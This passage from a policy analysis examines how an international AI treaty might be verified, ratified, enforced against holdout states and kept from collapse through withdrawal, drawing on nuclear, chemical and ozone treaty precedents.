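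Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at who did the inspecting in earlier treaties, using data from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre on 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties between 1959 and 2015. Under treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time, and international institutions supplied the inspectors 4.9% of the time. Under treaties with more members, international institutions supplied them 47.4% of the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of parties, since two governments can organise visits to each other more easily than a hundred can. An accused state also finds it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politics.

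They conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, and that bilateral arrangements will not be enough. But the same figures could support an American–Chinese arrangement without an international body, which would meet Kratsios's objection as he has stated it. Both conclusions need some caution, because thirty-three treaties is a small sample and several mechanisms can come from a single treaty. Many of the two-state treaties were also between Washington and Moscow, so the 95% may partly reflect the habits of those two governments.

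Brazil and Argentina offer a way to combine the two. Both had secretive nuclear programmes and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when they set up a joint agency in 1991, through which inspectors from each country check the other's plants. The same year they agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect alongside it. The United States and China could begin with a joint secretariat and later share its conclusions, but not the underlying data, with a wider body. Their rivalry is much worse than Brazil and Argentina's was, though. Brazil and Argentina had also both recently returned to civilian rule and had no nuclear weapons to give up.

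If the leading states did join a larger organisation, they would want seats on its council and some control over its decisions. A voting rule can give them that control without a veto. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council, or 31 of 41 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection needs 30 votes in favour on a council of 51, so 22 members can prevent one by withholding their votes. The second rule gives a leading state with many friends on the council far more protection against inspection.

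The first rule sounds tougher, but no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under it. Having a majority in theory helps little if no state wants to accuse a powerful country.

American officials would also want to use their own intelligence, partly in case the organisation was slow or timid. Arms-control treaties call satellites and similar tools national technical means. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed, forbids interference with them in Article XV, and the test-ban treaty has a similar rule, so the drafters of an AI treaty would have wording to copy. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find ten clauses against interfering with these tools and seven against hiding things from them, all in two-state treaties, but they seem to go too far in saying that it would be new for a multilateral AI treaty to protect them.

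China may dislike that wording. In the test-ban talks it opposed letting a government request an inspection on the basis of its own intelligence, because this would favour the countries with the best satellites and might serve as a pretext for spying. China eventually accepted a text that allows such evidence, and the Americans accepted the 30-vote threshold, which was higher than they had wanted. A similar trade is conceivable for AI, in which American intelligence would be admissible as evidence but the threshold for acting on it would be high. The organisation would then probably have good information but rarely carry out inspections.

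### The rules would freeze a hierarchy

Li Qiang's warning about an exclusive game expresses the objection that states behind in AI are most likely to raise, which is that the countries that reached the frontier first may write rules that also keep others from reaching it. Those countries can present the rules as safety measures, and may sincerely believe that they are.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why this objection matters. It counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if the country exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India had not, and it has always refused to join the treaty, which it regards as unequal. India was also missing from the launch list of the Norway–Finland Call, though not necessarily for the same reason.

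An AI treaty would create the same two classes if it let existing frontier developers continue under licence but barred new ones. It could instead impose equal duties, requiring anyone who trains a model above a certain size to declare it and admit inspectors. In practice, those duties would fall almost only on the United States and China for some years, which should appeal to middle powers.

But equal duties can produce an unequal result. If all countries stop training larger models on the same day, the United States keeps the best models, so it might agree and China could object. A cap above everyone's current level would give China room to catch up, so the United States could object instead. Neither a halt nor a cap satisfies both countries unless one of them receives something else in return.

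Naval negotiators made such a trade in 1922. Japan accepted three tons of capital ships for every five that Britain and the United States each kept, and in return both countries promised not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific. That made Japan's smaller fleet more secure in its own waters. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio anyway, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

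For AI, the obvious compensation is access to the technology's benefits, such as computing time, medical models or advanced chips. States far behind the frontier may care more about this than about inspections. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, says in Stokel-Walker that the UN can at least ensure that other countries are more than ground for the leaders to race over. China would want chips most of all, and the American government has been moving away from supplying them. Until that changes, Washington could hardly offer China equal prospects in AI, even if both countries accepted equal duties.

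### When a government would rather win

Better terms can persuade a government that would accept an agreement that revealed less, treated rivals more evenly or left more decisions to its members, but not one that expects to win the AI race and would rather win it than join. Daley writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

Trump's remarks of 26 September sound much more like the second kind of government. If a leader should not "open it up" while he is ahead, better protection of secrets during inspections or more American votes on the council would make no difference. His administration has nevertheless agreed to talks on incidents and testing and to an understanding on military decisions. It seems willing to accept arrangements that do not reduce the American lead.

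China's position is harder to read. Xi's appeals for human control have required no concessions from China so far, and China has shown no sign of offering to open a data centre to inspection. A country that is behind has good reason to favour restraint and might lose interest if it caught up.

Outsiders will find the two kinds of refusal hard to tell apart, because a government that wants to win has every reason to complain about inspectors and voting rules instead of admitting it. A negotiator could test this by offering terms that remove the complaints. For example, the two countries could notify each other of large training runs at publicly known data centres, without limiting the runs, creating an international body or disclosing anything about the models. An American government worried mainly about secrets, foreign bureaucrats or being held back would have little reason to refuse these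 terms, so a refusal would probably mean it was counting on surprising the other country.

Redrafting the treaty would not change that government's mind. It might reconsider if its lead shrank to a few months, or if its own companies' systems caused a disaster at home. Other states can do little about either, but they may be able to make staying outside the treaty less attractive.

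## Inducements and pressure on states that stay outside

Some states may stay outside an AI treaty even if its terms are good. The treaty cannot bind them without their written consent, which is void if members obtain it by an unlawful threat or use of force. Members can still make staying outside less attractive.

### What pressure the law allows

At the conference that drafted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, 19 states, most of them developing countries, proposed that economic and political pressure should also void a treaty. Western governments objected, and the 19 settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure.

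The International Court of Justice was similarly permissive in 1986. The United States had stopped aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90% and then banned all trade with it. The court held that these measures did not break the general rule against intervening in another state's affairs, but that the trade ban did break the two countries' 1956 commercial treaty. A government that wants to put economic pressure on a holdout should therefore check its trade agreements first.

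The rule on force is applied less strictly than it is written. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under a threat of American air strikes that the Security Council had not authorised. Its consent was arguably void, but Russia, Syria's main ally, had helped to arrange the deal, the Council endorsed it, and the other parties accepted Syria as a member.

A holdout should join once the benefits reserved for members, plus the penalties for outsiders, exceed the burden of the treaty. In the accession game, a leading state that lost 20 from restraint was only 2 short of joining when every other state had joined, so a benefit worth 3 would have been enough. The real gap is probably much wider because the American government values its lead so highly.

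### Benefits that only members receive

The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises help with peaceful nuclear energy to states that renounce nuclear weapons, but for two decades states outside the treaty could often buy much the same help. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes the main exporting countries, agreed to supply reactors and fuel to states not recognised as nuclear-weapon states only if they put all their nuclear material under safeguards. In 2008 the group exempted India at the urging of the United States, although India kept its weapons, stayed outside the treaty and opened only its civilian reactors to inspectors. A benefit meant for members gives states much less reason to join if a large supplier can make exceptions for countries it favours.

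The Chemical Weapons Convention's provision for emergency assistance would suit AI better. A party that suffers or fears a chemical attack can ask the others for protective equipment and medical help. An AI treaty could offer its members emergency help against AI-driven cyberattacks, which would appeal to countries with few incident response teams.

Access to the best models looked like a poor inducement while companies sold it almost everywhere. That changed for a few weeks in June 2026, when a US export-control order to Anthropic barred foreigners anywhere from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a licence, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يبحث عن طريقة لتجاوز حظر ترامب على نماذج «أنثروبيك»*. Days later, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use advanced American models, partly to strengthen their cyber defences (Japan Today's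 *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). A treaty could adopt a similar scheme and treat states as trusted if they accept inspections. But the United States would have to grant the access, so a coalition of middle powers cannot promise it unless the United States joins.

Sharing models could also spread the capability the treaty is meant to control. Mythos finds software flaws, which helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. The evidence on whether civilian nuclear technology carried a similar risk is disputed. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, while Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons.

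A developer can reduce the danger by keeping the model on its own servers, monitoring how members use it and cutting off anyone who misuses it. Canada had no such control over the CIRUS reactor once India was running it. But the easier it is to withdraw access, the less valuable it is to a government deciding whether to join. Macron warned in June that American companies could lose value if access to their models went on and off like a light, and he promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed (KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026)). A treaty could make the offer more attractive by allowing a cut-off only after the members had found a breach.

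Computing power is easier to share safely. Xinhua reported that participants at Bridgetown proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips used for AI, to give every country a basic level of computing. Pool operators could keep each job far below the size of a frontier training run. Guterres has also proposed a global fund for AI capacity-building, on top of a UN-supported network of 27 centres in five regions (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)).

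Expertise in testing may matter more to many governments. AI models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's account of a brief from the UN's scientific panel. A country that learned to test for this would benefit even if it had no frontier developer. But the UN wants to help everyone, and if a government can get the same help without accepting any duties, the help gives it no reason to accept them.

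Scher and colleagues describe another benefit for members, who could keep using AI chips as long as inspectors could check what the chips were doing. They call this a positive incentive to join, but it is an incentive only because their agreement would try to deny chips to everyone else.

### Trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of a treaty that used trade bans to penalise states for staying outside. Its parties banned imports of the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. They also stopped buying refrigerators, car air conditioners and some other products containing the chemicals from non-parties. A non-party could escape the bans by showing that it kept to the treaty's limits.

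These bans worked together with the treaty's entry-into-force condition, which required ratification by states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption. Suppose, for illustration, that joining costs a state 6 and losing all its trade in the restricted goods would cost it 10. If members make up a share *s* of the world market, an outsider loses 10*s*, so it will want to join once *s* passes 60%. A treaty that starts with two-thirds of the market costs each outsider at least 6.7 from the first day, and each new member increases that loss. But if a single country with half the market refuses to join, the others can never impose a loss of more than 5, which is less than the cost of joining, so the bans give no outsider enough reason to join.

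South Korea, which made ozone-depleting chemicals and exported cars and refrigerators, joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. The usual explanation is that it feared the protocol's trade bans. China and India also wanted money. In 1990 the parties created a $160 million fund to help developing countries switch to other chemicals, and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member state had joined.

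Conditions were much more favorable than they would be for AI. The United States, one of the largest producers, had pushed for the treaty, and chemical companies expected to sell substitutes. Frontier AI companies have no obvious substitute to sell, and the country with the largest ones is the most likely to stay outside.

Trade rules have helped bring a leading state into a treaty at least once. Since 2000, the Chemical Weapons Convention has barred its parties from trading certain industrially useful chemicals with states outside it. In 1997, American manufacturers warned the Senate that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if it rejected the convention. The warning probably helped persuade some senators, but two presidents had already backed the treaty, so the threat of lost trade only had to help a willing government win a vote.

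An AI treaty would also have trouble identifying the goods it restricted. The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered banning products made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a banned solvent, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Customs officers can recognise an AI chip, but they would struggle to tell software written by a forbidden model from any other software.

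### Making the rules a condition of sale

In his message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued instead that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call. France could not impose this condition alone on products sold across the EU, because the EU sets the rules of its single market.

A European law could require AI companies to accept the Paris principles before selling a model in Europe, even if their governments refuse to join any agreement. Such a law would not need US consent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in Paris although the United States did not, while Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc reported the next day. But the Paris text contains no shared limits on risk, so a company gives up little by signing it. The requirement would matter only if legislators turned the principles into specific duties, such as admitting outside evaluators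 before a model's release.

Even then, a company's own government could stop it from complying. Suppose a developer earns 20 units a year in Europe and outside evaluations cost it 5. It will accept the evaluations. But if its government threatens to cancel contracts worth 30 if it admits foreign evaluators, it will leave Europe. A direct order, like the one Anthropic received in June, would not even let it choose between the contracts and the European market.

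The most encouraging precedent for Macron is the United States' use of market access to get China to accept inspections. For years China stopped American regulators from examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove those companies from American exchanges if China kept the regulators out for three years. China agreed to inspections in August 2022. They took place in Hong Kong that autumn, and by December the American regulators reported full access.

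China appears to have protected its secrets before it let inspectors in. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies announced that they would voluntarily leave the New York exchange. China then let inspectors see the accounts of the companies that remained. A leading state might similarly let evaluators test the models its companies sell abroad while keeping its most sensitive models at home. Conditions of sale cannot cover those models because they are not sold.

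Europe also has less leverage over American AI companies than the United States had over Chinese ones. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance complained of foreign governments "tightening screws on US tech companies" and said America would not accept it (ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*). That June, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The EU has a much bigger market than Canada and could hold out longer. But its threat to exclude American models would be hard to believe while Macron is urging French companies to adopt AI quickly, as he did in December (Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA*, 2026).

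Small countries have less leverage. Mottley wants the terms of sale to include the power to cut off a model, and she agreed that a developer should have to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. Such terms would help protect Barbados, but a company that disliked them could stop selling there unless many small states demanded them together.

### Who could withhold chips

Frontier developers depend on Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory, TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and Japanese materials and equipment. In theory, the four governments could refuse to supply any country that stayed outside the treaty.

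So far they have mostly used this power at the request of the United States, against China. The Dutch government has blocked ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan added restrictions on other equipment after American pressure.

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would find it much harder to use the same power against the United States. If they threatened to stop supplying American companies, Washington could threaten them with something worse. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and American export rules can cover foreign products that depend on American technology. Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence, and South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops. The Netherlands would also be asking ASML to give up business from some of its best customers.

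Threatening to deny China the best machines if it stays outside the treaty would add little pressure, because members already refuse to sell it those machines. Members could offer to resume sales if China joined, which might be a large inducement, but the United States would probably have to agree.

A ban on sales also leaves a country with the chips it already has. They will wear out, but probably not before better algorithms let it train much more capable models on them.

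China has shown that a state can put this kind of pressure on the United States. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks the two countries agreed to a truce in which China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States suspended a recent extension of its export restrictions. This suggests roughly how much leverage a state needs to change American policy, and no middle power seems to have that much.

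### A duty imposed by the Security Council

The Security Council can also bind states that stay outside an agreement. In 2004, two months after A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution required every state to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups, secure dangerous materials and control exports.

Some governments complained that 15 states were legislating for everyone. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, voted for the resolution after receiving assurances that it would not apply to the past. Nearly every state has since reported on its laws to a committee, which can offer help but cannot send inspectors without an invitation. Many states have been slow to pass the laws they need.

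A UN Security Council resolution on AI, modelled on Resolution 1540, could require every state to punish the theft of model weights, keep dangerous models away from terrorists and report serious incidents. The great powers accepted Resolution 1540 partly because it was aimed at smugglers and terrorists and did not restrict their own arsenals. The United States and China might accept an AI version for the same reason. Like Britain, France and Russia, they could veto any resolution that limited their own training runs.

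### Force as a last resort

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes much further against outsiders. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to any non-party. Even ordinary advanced chips could go to outsiders only with the agency's permission. The draft encourages but does not require members to look for dangerous AI work in countries that have not joined.

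Under the draft, if there were credible evidence that an outsider was trying to build superintelligence, members would first impose sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans and appeal to the Security Council, unless time was too short. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military action. That member would have to act proportionately, limit harm to civilians, explain itself publicly and stop once the danger was over. The draft forbids using such action to take territory or change a regime.

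The legal basis for striking states that stay outside is weak. The UN Charter allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and governments disagree about how far it allows them to strike first. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Members of MIRI's treaty would agree among themselves not to treat such strikes as aggression, but the country under attack would not have agreed to that. A government that joined because it feared a strike could later claim that its consent was void.

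A single member could also launch a strike on its own judgement, since the agency's council would review it only afterwards. This is more worrying because the treaty counts any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt at superintelligence. An outsider that trained a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 could therefore become a target under rules it had never accepted.

Bombing can also lead a state to hide its programme. Iraq built a larger, secret one after it was bombed in 1981, although historians disagree about how much the attack contributed. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, so inspectors knew less than before. AI projects would probably be easier to move and hide than uranium plants.

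MIRI's drafters, who admit they are not well versed in international law, compare creating even one superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Someone who agrees with that comparison could accept a serious risk of war to prevent superintelligence. But most supporters of the Norway–Finland Call are asking for tests and incident reports, and many worry about dangers such as cyberattacks, for which bombing a foreign data centre would be far out of proportion. MIRI also assumes that the United States and China lead the coalition, and without them its last resort would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state.

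### Three holdouts

The same inducement or pressure can strongly influence one holdout and have almost no effect on another. Suppose a coalition faces a small state that hosts large foreign-owned data centres, a middle power with a national AI company, and a leading state.

| Instrument | Small host | Middle power with its own AI company | Leading state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits for members | Strong if they include computing power and expertise | Fairly strong if they include the best models and chips | Weak, since it already has more than most members could offer |
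| Trade bans | Strong if its suppliers have joined | Strong if its main markets have joined | Weak while it makes up much of the market |
| Conditions of sale | Little effect unless its customers must use approved data centres | Strong, since its company needs foreign customers | Can change what its companies sell abroad, if it lets them comply |
| Withholding chips | Very strong, though slow | Strong, though it may start building its own | Weak against the United States; largely used up against China |
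| Security Council duty | Binding, though hard to enforce | Binding, unless it has a veto | It can veto the duty |
| Force | Possible, but probably unlawful and likely to split the members | The same, with a greater risk of wider war | Could start a nuclear war |

Small states that host data centres are the least able to refuse inspection. Their data centres need new chips every few years, and foreign companies own most of what runs inside. If the countries that the chips and companies come from have joined, they can withhold the next shipment until the host admits inspectors. But if the United States has not joined, American companies can keep supplying the host, and the other members' threats will make little difference.

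France shows how a middle power might react. Macron says Europe's frontier model will have to come from Mistral, the French AI company, and admits that it is very hard to get ahead without TSMC and Nvidia (ABC Color's *Macron pide a líderes europeos "más fondos públicos" a la IA* (2026)). Losing those suppliers or its European customers would be very expensive for France. But as a permanent member of the Security Council, it could veto a duty that Canada or Germany would have to accept.

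Pressure on a middle power may also push it to become independent. In December Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, and concluded that Europe must invest where its dependence was most dangerous. Mistral and ASML are now planning European computing capacity together, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). If France expects a threat to last, it may join a treaty this year but also build capacity of its own that would make the treaty easier to leave in ten years.

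Against a leading state, the coalition's strongest instruments either fail or depend on that state's cooperation. Conditions of sale could still secure some access to commercial models, just as the American audit law won some access in China. For a limit on training, only the United States and China have comparable leverage over each other. The United States could offer China chips, and China could offer the United States a reliable supply of rare earths. Neither offer needs an international agency, though the two governments might want one to check that both were complying.

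## From signature to lasting commitment

If some mixture of chips, trade and pressure brings the American and Chinese presidents to sign an AI treaty, other people can still block, delay or weaken it. Legislators can refuse to ratify it, and officials can take years to carry it out. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998. Officials took another year to write the rules for industry, and inspectors first entered American commercial plants in 2000. Companies can lobby for exemptions or move their work to a country outside the treaty. A later government can also reverse the decision to join. The Obama administration signed the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, in 2013. In April 2019 President Trump told the National Rifle Association that the United States would withdraw its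 signature.

### A study of 128 agreements

Researchers call the shortfall between signatures and ratifications the ratification gap. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues looked for the causes of this gap in 128 arms-control agreements. The agreements date from 1817 to 2021, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026).

A few agreements account for much of the gap between signature and ratification. The researchers count 33 states that have signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, 25% of its signatories. The share is 27% for the Outer Space Treaty and 28% for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

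The researchers tested whether a treaty's design explains the difference. They compared the gap with the number of verification mechanisms (a stand-in for how intrusive inspections are), whether the treaty has procedures for compliance and disputes, and whether it has two parties or more. None had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. Treaties with more verification mechanisms tended to have slightly smaller gaps, perhaps because credible checks give states confidence, but the correlation was weak.

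If this is right, negotiators would gain little by weakening AI inspections to make a treaty easier to ratify. One of several reasons for caution is that the team did the work in a two-day research sprint in April 2026.

The number of mechanisms is also a crude measure of intrusion, since five kinds of written notice would count for more than one inspector with access to everything. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), from the same event, scores 31 agreements on a fuller measure that includes depth of access and whether a state can delay or refuse an inspection, but it does not compare those scores with the ratification gap. Even these scores are rough, because the Biological Weapons Convention gets 18.82 out of 100 despite having no inspectors.

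The data may be too sparse to reveal a link. The earlier Uppsala study of inspections found verification mechanisms in only 33 treaties. If the other agreements have none, any comparison of heavier with lighter verification depends on those 33. A correlation across 33 treaties must reach about 0.34 to be significant at the 5% level, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

They acknowledge that some of their participation figures differ from current UN records. According to the UN figures they cite, 25 of 143 signatories (about 17%) have yet to ratify the Arms Trade Treaty, and 21 of 95 (about 22%) have yet to ratify the nuclear ban treaty.

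The gap between signatures and ratifications also gives every state equal weight. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), gives 188 signatures and 179 ratifications for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a gap of about 5%. But the states that have signed and not ratified include the United States and China, and the treaty is not in force.

Selection bias is probably the biggest problem. States choose which treaties to negotiate, and if a powerful government won't accept an inspection clause, diplomats usually drop it before anyone signs. The inspection protocol for biological weapons that the United States rejected in 2001 never opened for signature, so it can't be counted as a treaty that failed because of its inspections. The strict treaties that reach signature may be the ones governments already wanted, which could by itself produce the weak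 tendency the researchers found.

The null result on design doesn't show what causes the gap. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think earlier research and individual cases point to domestic politics. They also doubt that the result applies directly to AI, because companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with laxer rules.

### Sixty-seven senators

The Senate's two-thirds rule requires 67 votes if all 100 senators take part. President Clinton sent the test-ban treaty to the Senate in September 1997, when Republicans held 55 seats. Even if every Democrat voted for it, he needed 22 Republicans, as *Correcting the Most Serious Mistake* (2022) points out.

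President Clinton won four Republican votes for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) describes how leading members of both parties tried to postpone the vote, most likely until 2001. Even some of the treaty's opponents wanted the delay. The attempt collapsed on 13 October 1999, and that evening the treaty failed to win even a majority. It was the first security treaty the Senate had defeated since the Treaty of Versailles, nearly 80 years earlier.

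An unratified promise can last for decades if each new president finds it convenient. Clinton promised to keep observing the American moratorium on nuclear tests even though the test ban treaty was unratified, and his successors kept to it. The last American test was in 1992. But in October 2025 Trump called for testing to resume, and he needed no vote to do so.

Without ratification, accusations of cheating are also harder to settle, as a dispute in February 2026 showed. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reports that the American under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of a secret explosion in June 2020, muffled in an underground cavity. China denies testing. The test-ban organisation found no sign of an explosion, but its network reliably detects only yields of about 500 tonnes or more, and DiNanno had spoken of tests designed for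 hundreds of tonnes. Inspectors could have visited the site if the treaty were in force. Two governments that built a monitoring system for AI but never ratified the right to inspect could end up in the same kind of argument over a hidden training run.

A president has routes other than a treaty. Treaties in the American constitutional sense have made up less than 7% of the country's international agreements since the Second World War era, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)*. Congress can authorise an agreement by ordinary law, which takes a majority in each house, although opponents in the Senate can usually insist on 60 votes. It approved the 1972 limits on American and Soviet strategic missiles this way. But American law forbids a president to accept militarily significant limits on the country's forces or armaments without either a treaty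 or an act of Congress. This restriction could well cover a cap on the Pentagon's own models, though it might not cover one on commercial AI companies.

### The Iran deal

President Obama's negotiators avoided the Senate's two-thirds vote on the Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 by writing it as a political agreement, which no state had to ratify. Congress gave itself a chance to reject the deal, and 58 senators voted to advance a resolution against it. The other 42 were enough to block the resolution, but if the deal had been a treaty, 34 opponents could have defeated it.

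This route produced quick results. By January 2016 Iran had shipped out most of its enriched uranium and removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges. Inspections were also strict, and Wan and colleagues give the deal the fourth-highest verification score of the 31 agreements they scored.

In March 2015, before the Iran nuclear deal was finished, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in stages. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade than the deal allowed.

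The Iran deal might not have lasted even if Obama had made it a treaty. The Constitution does not say how the United States leaves a treaty, and *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (Mulligan, 2018) describes a long dispute between Congress and presidents over who decides. In practice, presidents have decided alone. The Senate approved the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to five in 1988, and Trump gave notice of withdrawal from it nine months after he left the Iran deal.

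The votes of 67 senators would have mattered more for the political support they showed than for the legal status they conferred. Obama would have needed many Republicans to reach that number, and a Republican successor might have found it harder to abandon a deal his own party had supported. But Obama almost certainly could not have won those votes, so the realistic alternative was no deal.

For AI, a political agreement suits duties that a leader's successor would probably want to keep, such as exchanging incident reports or giving notice of large training runs. It is a poor basis for a limit on training, because a government would give up something valuable in return for a promise that the next American president, who takes office in January 2029, might not keep.

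### How China ratifies

Under China's 1990 law on concluding treaties, the State Council (the cabinet) submits important treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The committee decides whether to ratify, and the president acts on its decision. Since January 2023, officials have also had to report any treaty involving vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before they conclude it, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). A treaty on frontier AI would very likely fall under this rule.

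In China, the party's leaders would probably settle the matter before the Standing Committee voted. Foreign negotiators would not have to count votes as they do in Washington, but they would have little idea what was delaying a treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute delays like China's in ratifying the test-ban treaty to strategic calculation and to bargaining between the foreign ministry, the armed forces and other agencies.

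Sha, who negotiated that treaty for China, blames the US Senate. In *US can untie the nuclear knot* (2014), he gave his personal view that China "would definitely follow" if the United States ratified. Nobody has been able to test this. According to Kommersant, Russia applied similar reasoning when it withdrew its ratification to put itself on the same footing as the United States.

AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reported that Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation, wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify the test-ban treaty together. The two leading states could do the same with an AI treaty by submitting their ratifications on the same day. Neither would then risk being bound alone, although the US Senate could still delay both.

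Chinese law requires the same procedure for leaving a treaty as for joining it. An American president needs the votes of 67 senators to join a treaty but can, in practice, leave without any. If the same few leaders control both decisions in China, its stricter rule for leaving may add little protection.

### Leaving a treaty

Strong inspections have not kept states in their agreements. The four that Wan and colleagues score highest for verification are START I, New START, the INF Treaty and the Iran deal, and none is still working. START I, which cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, expired in 2009. Its replacement, New START, lapsed in February 2026. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty and the Iran deal.

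Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain those events. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served its notice in 1993, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*. The head of the IAEA insisted that a withdrawal could take effect only after three months. The treaty's members have never formally settled whether North Korea left.

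The INF Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal. The United States gave notice on 2 February 2019, citing Russian violations, and immediately stopped observing the treaty's limits. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August. The American armed forces had plainly used the notice period to prepare, because 16 days later they tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a range the treaty had banned.

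Iran may be the next case. In 2026, during renewed American and Israeli attacks, legislators introduced an urgent bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quoted one supporter's complaint that membership had "neither protected our country" nor prevented strikes on its nuclear sites. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reported that a member of parliament was still calling for withdrawal in mid-November. An AI treaty would face the same complaint if a member declared its data centres to inspectors and another country then sabotaged them.

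### Notice periods at AI's pace

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute are both close to four months, although the British one uses an 80% success rate. METR warns that its current tests are unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, a length the best models have already reached.

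If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(n/d) over a notice period of *n* months.

| Notice period | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months (Non-Proliferation Treaty) | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| Six months (INF Treaty) | 4.1 times | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
| Twelve months (MIRI's draft treaty) | 17 times | 8 times | 3.6 times |

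These factors measure the length of tasks, which is only loosely related to danger. Their significance also depends on what the treaty requires. If members only have to declare their training runs, their models keep improving during the notice period, and the other parties may face a considerably more capable rival by the time they can no longer monitor it. If the treaty has stopped larger training runs, the departing state must keep to the limit until it leaves, so a longer notice period gives the others more time without letting that state train anything new.

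The more important difference from nuclear weapons is how much work remains after a state leaves. North Korea did not test a bomb until October 2006, almost four years after announcing its withdrawal. A state that left an AI treaty with its data centres intact could begin a forbidden training run the same day. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100 chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

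A notice period therefore protects the other states only if inspectors stay until it ends. ASIL's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* explains that inspectors left on the government's orders ten days before North Korea announced its withdrawal, and that the safeguards agreement lasted only as long as the country belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI treaty could put inspection in a separate agreement that continues for a year after a state leaves the treaty.

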